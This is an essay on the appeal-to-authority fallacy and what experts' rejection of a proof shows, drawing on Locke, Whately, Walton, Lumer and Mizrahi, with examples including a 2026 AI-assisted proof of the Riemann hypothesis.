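# The Appeal to Authority: What Experts' Rejection of a Proof Does and Does Not Show

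## What an appeal to authority is and when it is a fallacy

An appeal to authority (*argumentum ad verecundiam*) supports a claim by citing a person or body that holds it, instead of giving reasons for the claim. Logic textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy, but people take most of what they know about medicine, history or physics on someone else's word. Mathematics is a hard test for such arguments because whether a proof is correct does not depend on who judges it. Suppose a mathematician posts a proof of a famous theorem, and specialists read it and say that it fails. Someone who cannot follow the proof hears this and concludes that the theorem is false.

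Something close to this could have happened in 2008. Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) opens with the technology site's old headlines on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. One from 2008 announces a claimed proof, and another from that year reports that prominent mathematicians had rebuked it. That proof did fail, but the hypothesis is true. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude.

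The bystander makes two inferences. The first, from "specialists say the proof fails" to "the proof fails", is an appeal to authority. Most of the literature on authority concerns this step, which is often sound. The second, from "the proof fails" to "the theorem is false", has a different fault.

### Argument, fallacy, authority

In logic, an argument is a set of statements (the premises) that someone offers as reasons for another statement (the conclusion). A proof is an argument in which every step must follow from what came before, and a step that does not follow is called a gap. A claimed proof is an argument that someone offers as a proof but whose correctness is still unsettled. An expert verdict is a specialist's stated judgement on a claim or a proof, considered apart from the reasons behind it.

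An appeal to authority uses a verdict of this sort as its premise. The entry *Misleading Appeal to Authority* on The Fallacy Files, a logic reference site, reduces the argument to two lines: authority A believes that P is true, therefore P is true. This is deductively invalid, since A can believe P and be mistaken. But every inference from a symptom to a disease or from a sample to a population is invalid in the same way, and people don't call all of those fallacies.

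The working definition of a fallacy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* is an argument that seems to be better than it really is. Some fallacies are formal, which means that any argument with the same logical form is bad, whatever it is about. An example is "If she is Brazilian, she speaks Portuguese; she speaks Portuguese; so she is Brazilian." The fault in an informal fallacy is in its content or use, so one has to look at the particular case to find it. Fallacious appeals to authority are informal. "My doctor says the lump is harmless" is a good reason for relief if the doctor is a physician who examined the lump, but not if the doctor's degree is in literature.

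The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* goes further than many textbooks and holds that most appeals to authority are not fallacious. That seems right, so someone who calls a particular appeal fallacious still has to show what is wrong with it.

### Locke's four sorts of argument

The name *ad verecundiam* comes from the English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Near the end of a chapter on reason, most of it an attack on the syllogism, Locke adds a short passage (book IV, chapter xvii, section 19 and after) on four sorts of argument that people use to win assent, or at least to silence opposition:

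- *Ad verecundiam*: citing the opinions of people whose learning, eminence or power has earned them a reputation, so that anyone who holds out looks immodest.
- *Ad ignorantiam*: demanding that the opponent accept the proof on offer or produce a better one.
- *Ad hominem*: pressing the opponent with the consequences of his own principles or concessions.
- *Ad judicium*: using proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability.

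All four kinds of argument occur in disputes over proofs. An author who tells critics to accept the argument or find a better one is arguing *ad ignorantiam*. A critic who reminds the author that he denied, in an earlier paper, the lemma he now uses is arguing *ad hominem* in Locke's sense, which does not involve insults. A critic who says that the whole department rejects the proof and that the author is in no position to disagree is arguing *ad verecundiam*. A critic who shows that one line does not follow from the line before is arguing *ad judicium*.

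Locke ranked this last sort above the others because it alone "brings true instruction with it". Each of the others can succeed without bringing the listener any nearer the truth. Someone who keeps quiet out of respect has not learned whether the other person is right. Failing to think of a better proof does not make the one offered a good one. Someone caught in a contradiction learns that he is wrong somewhere, but his opponent may be wrong too. Locke allowed that the other sorts may dispose a listener to receive the truth, but he held that the truth itself has to come from proofs and arguments.

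According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke used the word "fallacy" for errors in syllogisms and never for *ad verecundiam* arguments, which later writers classed as fallacies. It is also doubtful that he was thinking mainly of experts. He writes about dignity, modesty, pride and insolence, and the encyclopedia suggests "appeal to modesty" as the better translation. On this reading, Locke was warning against giving way to a social superior out of embarrassment.

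A weakness of this reading is that Locke also lists learning among the things that give people authority, and one of his examples is a "learned Doctor". His complaint does apply to experts in one respect, since a bystander who trusts the specialists may correctly believe that the proof fails without knowing which step is wrong.

### What Whately added

Richard Whately, a British churchman and logician, gave quite different accounts of authority in *Elements of Logic* (1826) and *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). *Whately on Arguments Involving Authority* (Hansen, 2006) compares the two.

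In the *Logic*, Whately takes an *ad verecundiam* argument to be about the listener. It argues that because you revere X, and X holds that P, you must admit P to be consistent. Whately considers this a fair way to deal with a stubborn opponent. It becomes a fallacy when the speaker drops the words "you are bound to admit" and claims to have established P. A student who has always taken a certain professor's word on number theory may owe an explanation for doubting the professor's verdict on a proof today, but that does not show whether the proof is correct.

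In the *Rhetoric*, Whately grants a presumption in favour of the most eminent people in a field on questions that belong to it, such as physicians on medicine. A presumption is a position that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. The conclusion is then "presumably P", which is a claim about the subject and no longer only about the listener, though new information can overturn it.

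Whately also listed two reasons for discounting the judgment of eminent people. Such people tend to be jealous of anyone who brings to light something they did not know, especially if it would replace what they have learned and taught. They also favour whatever shows their superiority over the uninitiated. Both reasons apply well to a specialist who receives a proof from an outsider. Hansen finds this perplexing, because Whately offers no reply to these suspicions, and at full strength they would always leave the burden of proof on the experts. Hansen's more charitable reading treats them as extra conditions, so that an appeal to authority is good only if neither self-interest nor vanity is behind the verdict. This reading is also more useful, because a motive that every expert always has cannot help anyone tell a good verdict from a bad one.

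The reformer Jeremy Bentham had taken a stricter position two years before the *Logic*, in the *Handbook of Political Fallacies* (1824). He set four conditions for a reliable appeal to authority and held that an appeal that fails any one of them has no strength. In debate, he thought, a speaker commits the fallacy by using authority in place of relevant arguments he could have made. A referee who can name the gap in a proof but cites only his own reputation would be committing it.

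### The textbook conditions

Modern textbooks still set conditions for a legitimate appeal to authority, and they agree on most of them. The appeal fails when the person cited is no authority. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is believing that the moon is covered with dust because the president of the neighbourhood association said so. The appeal also fails when the person is an authority in the wrong field. Lander University's *Ad Verecundiam (Argument from Authority) Explained with Examples* uses the chemist Linus Pauling, whose Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace did not make him an expert on whether vitamin C prevents cancer. The Fallacy Files gives the example of Arthur Conan Doyle, who announced in a debate on spiritualism that his notebook held the names of 160 believers, among them scientists, generals and admirals, though military command does not make someone an expert on whether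 ghosts exist.

Mathematical fields are narrow. A prize-winning geometer may be little better able than a good graduate student to judge a proof in analytic number theory, and newspapers that quote "a leading mathematician" seldom make clear whether that person works in the relevant field.

Lists differ in their other conditions. The University of Arizona's student handout, *Fallacy of Appeal to Authority*, puts bias or a conflict of interest first, and some other lists include misquotation. Lander University adds that the authority must be able to give grounds for the statement, so a specialist who says that a proof fails should be able to say where.

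The Fallacy Files has one more condition, that an expert's word should not replace observation or calculation when either can answer the question, because the expert's word is weaker evidence. Its example is the attempt to determine the value of pi from passages in the Old Testament. A proof can be checked, so the condition counts against a specialist who repeats a colleague's opinion without reading the paper. It counts much less against a bystander, because checking a research proof can take years of training that the bystander does not have.

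These conditions apply to rejections as much as to endorsements. After Alpöge's proof appeared, one person claimed to have refuted it, and many others repeated the claim. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, treats the people who spread the claim as more important to the story than the person who made it. Saying "someone has debunked it" is also an appeal to authority, so readers still need to know who that person is and what their field is.

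Everyone accepts that when experts disagree, quoting only the ones who suit you proves nothing, but reference works differ on whether a single dissenter counts as disagreement. The Stanford entry says that when authorities are divided, it is an error to rest one's view on just some of them, and it makes no exception for a lone dissenter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does make an exception, for "the occasional lone wolf". The Fallacy Files warns against relying on an expert whose opinion is unrepresentative, and advises finding out what the consensus is and relying on that.

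The difference matters for claimed proofs because the author is very often a trained specialist who thinks the proof correct. If one dissenter is enough to divide the authorities, no one could appeal to the experts who reject such a proof, since its author would always disagree with them. The condition cannot be meant to let any one expert rule out an appeal to all the others, so the exception for a lone dissenter looks like the better rule. It leaves open how many dissenters make a real division, and none of these works gives a number. The exception also does not help in more mixed cases, such as the long dispute over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory, where specialists have taken both sides.

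### Knowledge and office

Whately also distinguished two senses of "authority." A historian's authority is a claim to deference, which can range from absolute infallibility to the faintest presumption. A magistrate's authority is a claim to obedience, which has no degrees, because the magistrate either has the right to give the order or does not. The logician Józef Bocheński later called the two kinds epistemic and deontic authority, and Douglas Walton called them cognitive and administrative. According to Battersby's *Appeals to Authority*, the kind that students of critical thinking need to assess is epistemic authority. Walton's scheme for arguments from expert opinion leaves them open to a set of critical questions.

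One person can have both the authority of an expert and the authority to make rulings. *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy* (2014) gives the example of a physician who offers an expert opinion when advising a patient on medication and makes a ruling when revoking an elderly patient's driving licence. The paper discusses Walton's proposal that the fallacy often arises from confusing the two. People tend to think a ruling is less open to challenge than an opinion, so a listener who mistakes an expert's opinion for a ruling starts to feel that questions are out of place, and the discussion ends too early. Sometimes the speaker encourages this mistake by telling the listener that he has no right to ask questions.

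Some rulings also create the fact they state, as when an official with the right powers pronounces a couple married. In mathematics, a journal editor can decide whether a paper appears and a prize committee can decide who gets the money, but neither decision can make a mathematical claim true. Yaron Druckman (2026), reporting for the Israeli news site ynet on rival claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, writes that a solution must be published in a leading journal, undergo at least two years of scrutiny by mathematicians, and gain their broad acceptance before it is recognized. Those are sensible conditions for an institution to set, but whether the hypothesis is true does not depend on them.

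Official decisions usually rest on the judgement of people who know the subject, so a journal's rejection of a proof indirectly carries some of their authority. But editors also reject papers for being too long, too narrow or of too little interest to their readers, and someone who knows only that a journal rejected a proof cannot tell why. The referee's report would be far better evidence than the editor's letter.

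### The speaker, the argument and the conclusion

A speaker's standing, the quality of the argument and the truth of the conclusion are separate matters, and most mistakes about authority come from inferring one directly from another.

A speaker's standing matters when they ask to be believed. If a witness reports something that nobody else saw, we can rely only on the witness's honesty and eyesight. But anyone with the training can inspect an argument's premises and steps. A proof is the extreme case, because nothing in it depends on who wrote it.

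A bad appeal to authority infers that a claim is true because the speaker has good standing. The fallacy called *ad hominem* in its modern sense, an irrelevant attack on the person who argues, makes the same mistake in reverse by inferring that a claim is false because the speaker has bad standing. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who dismisses a young woman's account of Kepler's astronomy because she is only fifteen. Her age may be a reason not to take her word as an expert's, but her reasoning should be judged on the evidence. Likewise, a busy specialist can reasonably doubt that an amateur's proof will be worth the time to read, but an author's amateur status never makes a proof wrong.

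A bystander who concludes from a failed proof that the theorem is false confuses the argument with its conclusion. Logicians call this mistake the argument from fallacy. The bystander reasons that if the proof is correct, the theorem is true, and that since the proof is not correct, the theorem is false. This reasoning is invalid. By the same logic, if rain makes the street wet and it is not raining, the street must be dry, but someone may have just washed it.

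Bad arguments often reach true conclusions. A child who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the method fails on almost every other fraction. Likewise, if a critic's objection to a proof is confused, the proof may still contain a gap that the critic missed.

### What a specialist may mean by rejecting a proof

"The experts reject it" can report at least four different judgements, and they bear on the theorem in very different ways.

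A specialist may dismiss a claimed proof because they don't trust its author. Perhaps the author has announced three proofs of the same conjecture before, or writes as if unaware of the standard obstacles to a solution. Specialists receive more claimed proofs than they can read, so they have to sort them somehow. This judgement of the author can reasonably lead a bystander to expect the proof to fail, but a specialist who has gone no further has not yet judged the proof or said anything about whether the theorem is true.

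A specialist may also reject a proof because they cannot follow it. The definitions may be unclear, the steps too large, or the argument too long and strange to hold in mind. These are complaints about the writing or the reader's preparation, and a correct proof can prompt them. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a formal programming language instead of as a conventional paper, and the headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans. The proof passed independent checks by computer. *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who rebuilt the proof on his own machine, put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero". An argument that no one can read may fail to give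 anyone understanding, which Locke would have minded, but it can still be correct.

Often the specialist means that a step fails. If the specialist is right, the proof fails as written, though the author may be able to repair it. The theorem itself remains about as credible as it was before the proof appeared. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and less than a day later it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Anyone who had come to believe one of those three results because of its manuscript lost that reason for believing it, but gained no reason to think the result false. The rebuke of 2008 was of this kind, and a specialist could join in it while still expecting the Riemann hypothesis to be true.

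A specialist's verdict bears directly on the theorem only when the specialist means that the theorem itself is false. The usual evidence is a counterexample, a case in which everything the theorem assumes holds but its conclusion does not. The specialist may instead show that the theorem contradicts a result already proved. Either one also shows that the proof is wrong, even if no one has found the gap, because a correct proof cannot have a false conclusion. A specialist who can find a gap in the proof may have only a hunch about whether the theorem is true, and trusting the verdict on the proof is not a reason to trust the hunch. It therefore helps to ask whether any of the experts who rejected a proof has a counterexample.

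## Expert opinion as a presumption, and the objection that it is too weak

Whether the specialist can give a counterexample is one of several questions a listener can ask someone who cites an expert. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton collected such questions and attached them to a general pattern he called argument from expert opinion, an appeal to authority in which the authority is an expert. Whately had granted experts a presumption but listed only two reasons for discounting it. Walton tried to describe more fully how the presumption arises and what removes it. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, counts the resulting approach among the major paradigms in the study of argument.

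### Walton's scheme

An argumentation scheme is the pattern that remains when letters replace the particular people and claims in a common kind of argument. Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, gives the scheme for expert opinion three premises:

- E is an expert in domain D.
- The claim A belongs to D.
- E asserts that A is known to be true.

The conclusion is that A "may plausibly be taken to be true". Suppose E is a specialist in analytic number theory and A is the statement that a certain proof about prime numbers fails. If E asserts A, a listener may presume, for now, that the proof fails. Walton calls the argument defeasible, meaning that new information can cancel the conclusion even if every premise stays true. For instance, the listener may learn that the specialist had been reading an old draft.

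Walton also has a longer version, which adds the premise that if an expert asserts a claim in the expert's own domain, the claim is plausibly true. The argument then has the form of modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), which textbooks treat as valid without exception. Walton holds, with the logician Bart Verheij, that the form also has a looser use, in which "if P then Q" is a rule with exceptions and Q stands until someone finds one. He borrows an example from a logic textbook, which predicts a man's acquittal from two premises: that a good lawyer will get him acquitted, and that he has one. An acquittal is reasonable to expect, but the other side may have a better lawyer.

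New information can cancel a conclusion by showing that it is false or by removing the reason for it. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, takes this distinction from the philosopher John Pollock, who called the two kinds of information rebutters and undercutters. Someone who sees an object that looks red has a reason to think it is red. If they learn that a red lamp is shining on it, they lose that reason, though the object may still be red. Similarly, the listener who hears about the old draft loses a reason to think that the current proof fails but gains no reason to think it correct. A computer check that accepted the proof would rebut the specialist's verdict.

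Walton's longest example is a marble statue of a young man that the J. Paul Getty Museum bought for seven million dollars in 1985 as an ancient Greek work. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of the stone's surface. He concluded that this takes many centuries and that no forger could have made the statue. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same change in a laboratory. Her result undercut Margolis's verdict without showing that the statue was a forgery, and the museum now labels it "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

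### The six questions and the burden of proof

With each scheme Walton supplies critical questions, the standard questions that an argument of that kind must survive to keep its force. Expert opinion has six:

- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
- Field: does E's expertise cover the field that A belongs to?
- Opinion: what exactly did E say, and does it imply A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
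- Consistency: does A agree with what other experts say?
- Backup evidence: does E have evidence for A?

Suppose Ana tells Ben that a proof fails because a specialist said so, and Ben asks whether the specialist works in the right field. On Walton's 2005 account, Ana's argument loses its force until she answers. If she can reply that the specialist has published on prime numbers for twenty years, her argument regains its force and the burden of proof passes to Ben, who must ask something else or accept the conclusion for now. Walton thinks the argument gets stronger with each good answer.

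This makes objecting very easy. Ben could block every appeal to an expert just by going through the list of questions, each of which has its own subquestions. Walton recalls that in 2001 Chris Reed, later his co-author on the standard book on schemes, asked whether the critical questions could appear as statements in a diagram of the argument. Walton could not see how, because some of the questions defeat the argument just by being asked, while others do so only if the asker has evidence.

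He eventually assigned the burden question by question. Carneades, a computer program for modelling arguments that Walton worked on, treats the expert's competence, the field and the assertion as ordinary premises. It treats the claim that the assertion has evidence behind it as an assumption, so Ana must supply some evidence as soon as Ben asks for it. The other two questions concern exceptions. If Ben suggests that the specialist is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, Ana may answer "not as far as anyone knows", and her argument stands until Ben produces evidence.

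This also limits Whately's suspicion of jealous experts. If jealousy is an exception in Walton's sense, the suspicion has no force until someone offers evidence that this specialist was jealous on this occasion.

### Three specialists say this proof fails

How far would the six questions get a bystander who hears that three specialists have rejected a proof?

The opinion question is the easiest to answer, because the bystander can find the full quotations or write to the three specialists and ask, but it is also the one people skip most often. The three may have said quite different things. If one named a gap, another declined to read past page ten, and the last repeated what the first told him at a conference, then only one specialist has judged the proof.

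It is a little harder to tell whether the experts work in the right field, because a proof's field depends on its methods as well as its theorem. A proof about prime numbers may rest on a long geometric argument, and three number theorists could understand what the theorem would imply but misjudge the geometry. As a rough check, a bystander can compare the proof's topics and references with the specialists' own publications.

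An expert's degrees, posts and publications are easy to look up. But Walton also asks whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious, and a list of publications does not answer those questions. For a proof, conscientiousness is probably the most important of the three. A specialist who spent a month on the argument and one who spent twenty minutes on the introduction may both say "it doesn't work" in the same confident tone. Only the specialists know how long they spent, so a bystander has to ask them and believe the answer.

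Trustworthiness is harder for an outsider to judge. Colleagues may know that a specialist is working on a rival proof, or that she has always admitted her mistakes promptly, but little of this reaches the public. Under the assignment of burdens in Carneades, an outsider can presume that the three specialists are reliable until there is some sign that they aren't. This presumption carries little risk if the specialists are strangers to the author, but more if they have spent years in a public quarrel with him.

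The consistency question is hard to answer when nobody else has commented on the proof, because the other experts may agree with the three or may not have read it. Walton illustrates open disagreement with a made-up case in which Bob, an expert, asserts a claim and Bill, another expert, denies it, each with evidence. The two arguments cancel out. If someone then shows that Bill has lied in the past, Bill's argument drops out and Bob's stands.

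For Walton, such cases can also depend on the standard of proof required. Carneades has four standards, from a scintilla of evidence to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The three rejections might be reason enough for a student not to build a thesis on the theorem, but not nearly enough for another specialist to skip reading the proof.

The backup evidence question is the hardest to settle and the most useful to ask. The specialists can answer it by naming the line that does not follow and saying why. A bystander can confirm that they answered and that all three named the same line, but he cannot tell whether the objection is right, which is why he needed an expert. As Walton words the question, any evidence satisfies it, even bad evidence. The answer is still useful because the proof's author can reply to it, and a specialist who trusts none of the three can check the line.

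### The missing link

Walton's list does not make clear which part of the argument each question challenges. The argumentation theorist Jean Wagemans sorted the questions using pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory that treats arguing as a discussion under agreed rules and a fallacy as a violation of one of them. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, describes the result before criticizing it.

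Wagemans divides the argument into a stated reason, that an expert asserts the opinion, and an unstated principle, that an expert's assertion makes an opinion acceptable. He lists two supports for the reason: the person is an expert in the relevant field, and some source proves that the person said it. He lists three for the principle: the expert is personally reliable, can provide further evidence, and agrees with other experts.

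The sorting separates two failures that are easy to confuse. If a newspaper misquoted a specialist, there is no expert verdict on the proof. If the specialist skimmed the proof, there is a verdict, but it gives little support to the claim that the proof fails. Wagemans's scheme also raises the more basic question of whether an expert's assertion is a sign of truth.

The philosopher Christoph Lumer thinks Walton never answered that question. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes* (2016), he points out that the standard scheme has no general premise connecting an expert's saying something with its being true, so a listener who works through all six critical questions never checks that connection. Walton and his co-authors considered adding such a premise and admitted that it would work, but left it out for reasons Lumer finds superficial.

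Lumer tests the idea that the critical questions provide the support for an argument's conclusion by applying it to argument from position to know, a closely related scheme in which the source need not be an expert. Only one of that scheme's questions, whether the source is honest and reliable, adds anything new, so he includes a further premise that the source is both. No questions then remain, but the argument is still uncertain, and nothing in Walton's theory explains why its premises support its conclusion or how strongly.

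He also objects to making the quality of an argument depend on a dialogue, because the same argument would then be good with a simple listener, who accepts nearly everything, and bad with a clever one, who accepts nearly nothing. This seems right for rejected proofs, since a report that three specialists found a gap does not become better evidence because the listener was too shy to ask anything.

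Lumer's version keeps Walton's premises and adds two. The first gives the share of experts' claims in their field that are true, and the second is that the listener has no better relevant information. The claim's probability then equals that share. Walton had rejected probabilities for such arguments because two experts who contradict each other would make both a claim and its negation highly probable, which is impossible. Lumer replies that the second expert's statement is itself relevant information, so the listener must start again from the larger body of evidence. He adds that the same case is a problem for Walton's scheme, which would yield both the claim and its negation.

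Walton conceded in 2005 that there was no widely accepted system for evaluating schemes that are neither deductive nor inductive, and he defended his own by studying many real examples. That is a fair way to find out which arguments people use and where they go wrong, but it does not explain why anyone should presume that an expert is right. The obvious explanation is that experts usually are. Lumer's share can be hard to know, and he allows rough estimates. But if the presumption rests on how often experts are right, someone can try to measure that.

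### Mizrahi's case against expert opinion

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks that researchers have measured it and that the results are bad. The argument he attacks is "Expert E says that p; therefore p", where the truth of p is unknown and the expert's word is the only reason on offer. Mizrahi sets aside appeals to what most experts in a field agree on. Nor is he complaining merely that experts can be wrong, since that is true of every defeasible argument. His claim is that the expert's word gives the conclusion little support or none:

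1. Arguments from expert opinion are weak unless an expert's saying that p makes p significantly more likely to be true.
2. Empirical studies of expertise show that it does not.
3. Therefore arguments from expert opinion are weak.

For the first premise he offers a comparison. Nobody would trust a watch that gave the right time only 55% of the time, and he sees no reason to be more lenient with people. For the second he cites research from several fields:

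- Philip Tetlock (2005) studied predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists over a long period. The experts did only slightly better than chance and much worse than decision procedures, which are fixed step-by-step rules for reaching a judgement.
- David Freedman (2010) compiled findings on many professions. About two thirds of the results in leading medical journals are rejected within a few years, and a physician's diagnosis has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong in a way that could seriously harm the patient. Tax returns that professionals prepare are more likely to contain errors than those that non-professionals prepare.
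- Robyn Dawes (1994) found that clinical psychologists achieved no better outcomes in therapy than non-experts.
- Wilson and colleagues (1997) found that attending physicians predicted elderly patients' wishes about end-of-life care no better than interns did, despite having spent much more time with the patients.
- At Cook County Hospital, emergency staff recognised heart attacks with 95% accuracy when they followed a decision procedure and 75% when they relied on their own judgement.

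Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, adds a conclusion from his 2018 paper, that experts' judgements are open to much the same cognitive biases as those of novices. If training does not remove these biases, it is less clear that experts' reasoning deserves more trust. This counts against the reply that experts, even when they lack information about the future, are trained to reason better with the information they have.

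Mizrahi also argues from Walton's own questions, without relying on the studies. If the expert has no evidence for the claim, that is a stronger reason to reject it than her word is to accept it. If she has evidence, it supports the claim, and the listener can go to it directly and "cut the middleman". He argues similarly about consistency with other experts. If they disagree with her, their disagreement outweighs her word, and if they agree, the listener is relying on their agreement as well. So the listener never believes the claim just because she said it.

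This argument seems to fit proofs well, because a real gap makes a proof fail whatever the reputation of the specialist who found it. But the bystander cannot see the gap. Mizrahi allows that a listener may need the middleman to explain the evidence, and he says that the existence of evidence can count in a claim's favour even when the listener has no access to it. However, the bystander knows that the evidence exists because a specialist told him, so he is still relying on her word, though for a slightly different claim.

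The part of the argument about agreement has a different problem. Mizrahi treats agreement among experts as a better reason than one expert's word, yet he also concludes that an expert's word is statistically irrelevant to the truth of what she says. If so, the agreement of a hundred experts would be irrelevant too. Agreement can be evidence only if each opinion is at least weak evidence. Experts who are right 55% of the time would meet that condition, as long as they judged independently.

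### The replies

Walton answered that Mizrahi had attacked a stripped-down version of the argument. He agreed that people commit a fallacy when they leap from "an expert said so" to "it is so", but he thinks their mistake is skipping the critical questions. He also argued that the linking premise need not be a strict rule or a statistical one, since it can be a rule with exceptions. Mizrahi had tried to answer the complaint about the stripped-down version in advance. He applied Walton's full scheme to the 1989 announcement by two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, and the conclusion was still false.

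One failure does little harm to a defeasible scheme, and asking the consistency question would have exposed this one as soon as other laboratories could not repeat the result. Walton is less convincing when he denies that an expert's statement must make a claim significantly more likely to be true. David Botting, a later critic of Mizrahi, could not see how Walton could deny this. A rule that held in only half of all cases would hardly be a rule with exceptions.

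Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, defends experts with five arguments. One is that, by the usual definitions, an expert knows much more about a subject than most people, so someone who does no better than chance only passes for an expert. Seidel warns that this reply can protect experts from any evidence at all, because one could deny that anyone who failed a test was an expert. Mizrahi makes the same complaint. The distinction does answer one of Mizrahi's examples, an FBI estimate that counterfeiting costs American businesses $200–250 billion a year. The bureau had no record of how it had reached the figure, and skill at catching counterfeiters does not make anyone good at estimating such losses.

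Seidel's most useful arguments are about what the studies measured. Tetlock tested predictions, which go beyond what anyone yet knows, but experts also report established facts, explain them and find mistakes. An expert whose predictions are no better than guesses may still do these other things well. For example, a historian who is hopeless at predicting next year's election may be an excellent source on the elections of the last century.

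Seidel also notes that nearly all the studies come from politics, medicine, psychology and economics. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who thought economic predictions "notoriously unreliable" because so many influences interact in an economy. Seidel argues that peculiarities of these fields must be ruled out as the cause of the poor results before the results are extended to experts in general. Complexity alone does not always make experts unreliable, though. To predict a match in the Chinese football league, he would ask the coach of the national team rather than toss a coin.

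He also argues, about Freedman's figures on medical journals, that scientists' expertise is relative to what their contemporaries know, and that in a field making progress one should expect later work to overturn many published results. This is a fair point, but a patient who took a drug because of one of those results was relying on it being true, so high rates of rejection are still a reason to be cautious about new findings.

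Seidel's last argument is that Mizrahi undermines his own position. Mizrahi believes that the cold fusion result was wrong because other experts reported that they could not repeat it, and his belief that experts do badly also rests on researchers' reports. Mizrahi had replied in advance that he relies on the evidence, not on the people who gathered it. But he did not gather it himself, and he would not have given the same weight to reports from people picked at random. Seidel's point does count against a general distrust of experts, but it does not show that any particular group of experts deserves trust, since one can trust the researchers who counted the errors and distrust the forecasters who made them. Freedman, whose book supplies many of the figures, did not recommend general distrust either, and Walton quotes him as saying that to discard expertise altogether "would be reckless and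 dangerous".

Some of the figures are also weaker evidence than Mizrahi needs. If 1 in 12 diagnoses is dangerously wrong, that is alarming, but guessing would produce far more errors. The Cook County result shows that a rule beat the staff's own judgement, not that the staff were guessing.

Botting raised a related objection in 2018, that doing no better than non-experts is not the same as doing no better than chance. Mizrahi replied that novices know nothing about the subject, so they must be guessing, and a guesser is right half the time. That does not follow. The non-experts in the study of end-of-life care were interns, who have medical degrees. And a person who knows nothing can be right much more than half the time. If nine in ten claimed proofs of famous conjectures fail, someone who rejects every one without reading it is right 90% of the time. A specialist who reads them all and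 is also right 90% of the time does no better than that novice, but much better than chance.

Botting mainly objected to the first premise. According to Mizrahi, Botting thinks an argument from expert opinion can strongly support a tentative belief even when it does not justify outright belief. Mizrahi answers that this confuses how firmly someone believes a conclusion with how well the premises support it. He is right that these are distinct, but he sometimes requires the expert's word to make p significantly more likely and sometimes requires it to make p more likely true than false. A specialist's statement could meet the first standard but not the second by raising the probability of a surprising claim from one in a hundred to one in three. That would be strong evidence, though the claim would still probably be false.

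Botting also proposed that the argument rests on an ordinary induction, in which most of what an expert has said on the subject was correct, so the next thing they say probably is too. Mizrahi accepts that this would be a strong argument if its premise were true, but denies that the premise is true of any expert. So they disagree here about experts' track records, which may well differ from one field to another.

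### From forecasts to proofs

None of the studies Mizrahi lists tested mathematicians on proofs, so his conclusion applies to them only if judging a proof is like predicting an election or guessing what a patient wants. It differs in an important way, because a specialist reading a proof has all the necessary information on the page, except for the earlier results the author cites. The forecaster lacks information that nobody has yet, and the physician lacks information that only the patient has.

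A mistaken verdict can therefore be shown to the person who made it. If a specialist says that a line does not follow, the author can supply the missing reason and both can inspect it, without waiting for an event such as an election to settle the question. Margolis's claim about the statue stood until Kastner ran a new experiment, whereas a mistaken objection to a proof can be refuted in one conversation. Authors can be shown their mistakes in the same way, which probably helps to explain how OpenAI could withdraw its faulty manuscripts so quickly.

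This is a reason to expect mathematicians' verdicts on proofs to be more accurate than political forecasts, but it is not a measurement. One reason for caution is that errors get corrected only when somebody looks again. Mathematicians who use an accepted theorem may run into an error. After a rejection most people stop reading, so if the specialist was wrong, her mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. By this reasoning, mistaken rejections should last longer than mistaken acceptances, unless the author is stubborn or well connected.

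The other is that mathematicians also make forecasts. Anyone with the training can check the claim "Line 40 does not follow". But "This gap cannot be repaired", "no proof along these lines will ever work" and "the conjecture is probably false" are predictions about work that nobody has done. Mizrahi's evidence bears much more on these predictions, which depend on a sense of what is likely and may stay untested for decades.

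Biases probably affect both kinds of statement, though not equally. A specialist who expects an outsider's proof to fail may read it impatiently, stop at the first unfamiliar step, and wrongly say that the proof fails. But if she names the step, her expectation no longer matters much, because others can examine the step without sharing her attitude to the author, which they can't do if she says only that the proof is hopeless.

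Naming the step also puts more of her reputation at stake. Jean Goodwin, a scholar of argument, has suggested that listeners can trust experts because experts would not risk their reputations unless they were confident. Mizrahi finds this weak because Fleischmann and Pons risked theirs and were wrong, and people who make bold claims in the media often gain attention. Goodwin's reasoning works better for a mathematician who publishes a precise objection under her own name, since a single reply can show her colleagues that she was mistaken. It hardly works for an anonymous referee, or for a remark to a journalist that the proof "has problems".

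Mizrahi's preference for procedures over judgement has a counterpart in mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Andrew Sutherland's report on Alpöge's proof gave the result of such a check, which did not depend on his opinion of the proof. A reader who has never run a proof checker still has to take Sutherland's word that he ran the check and that the proof passed.

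## Expert opinion as evidence whose strength can be calculated

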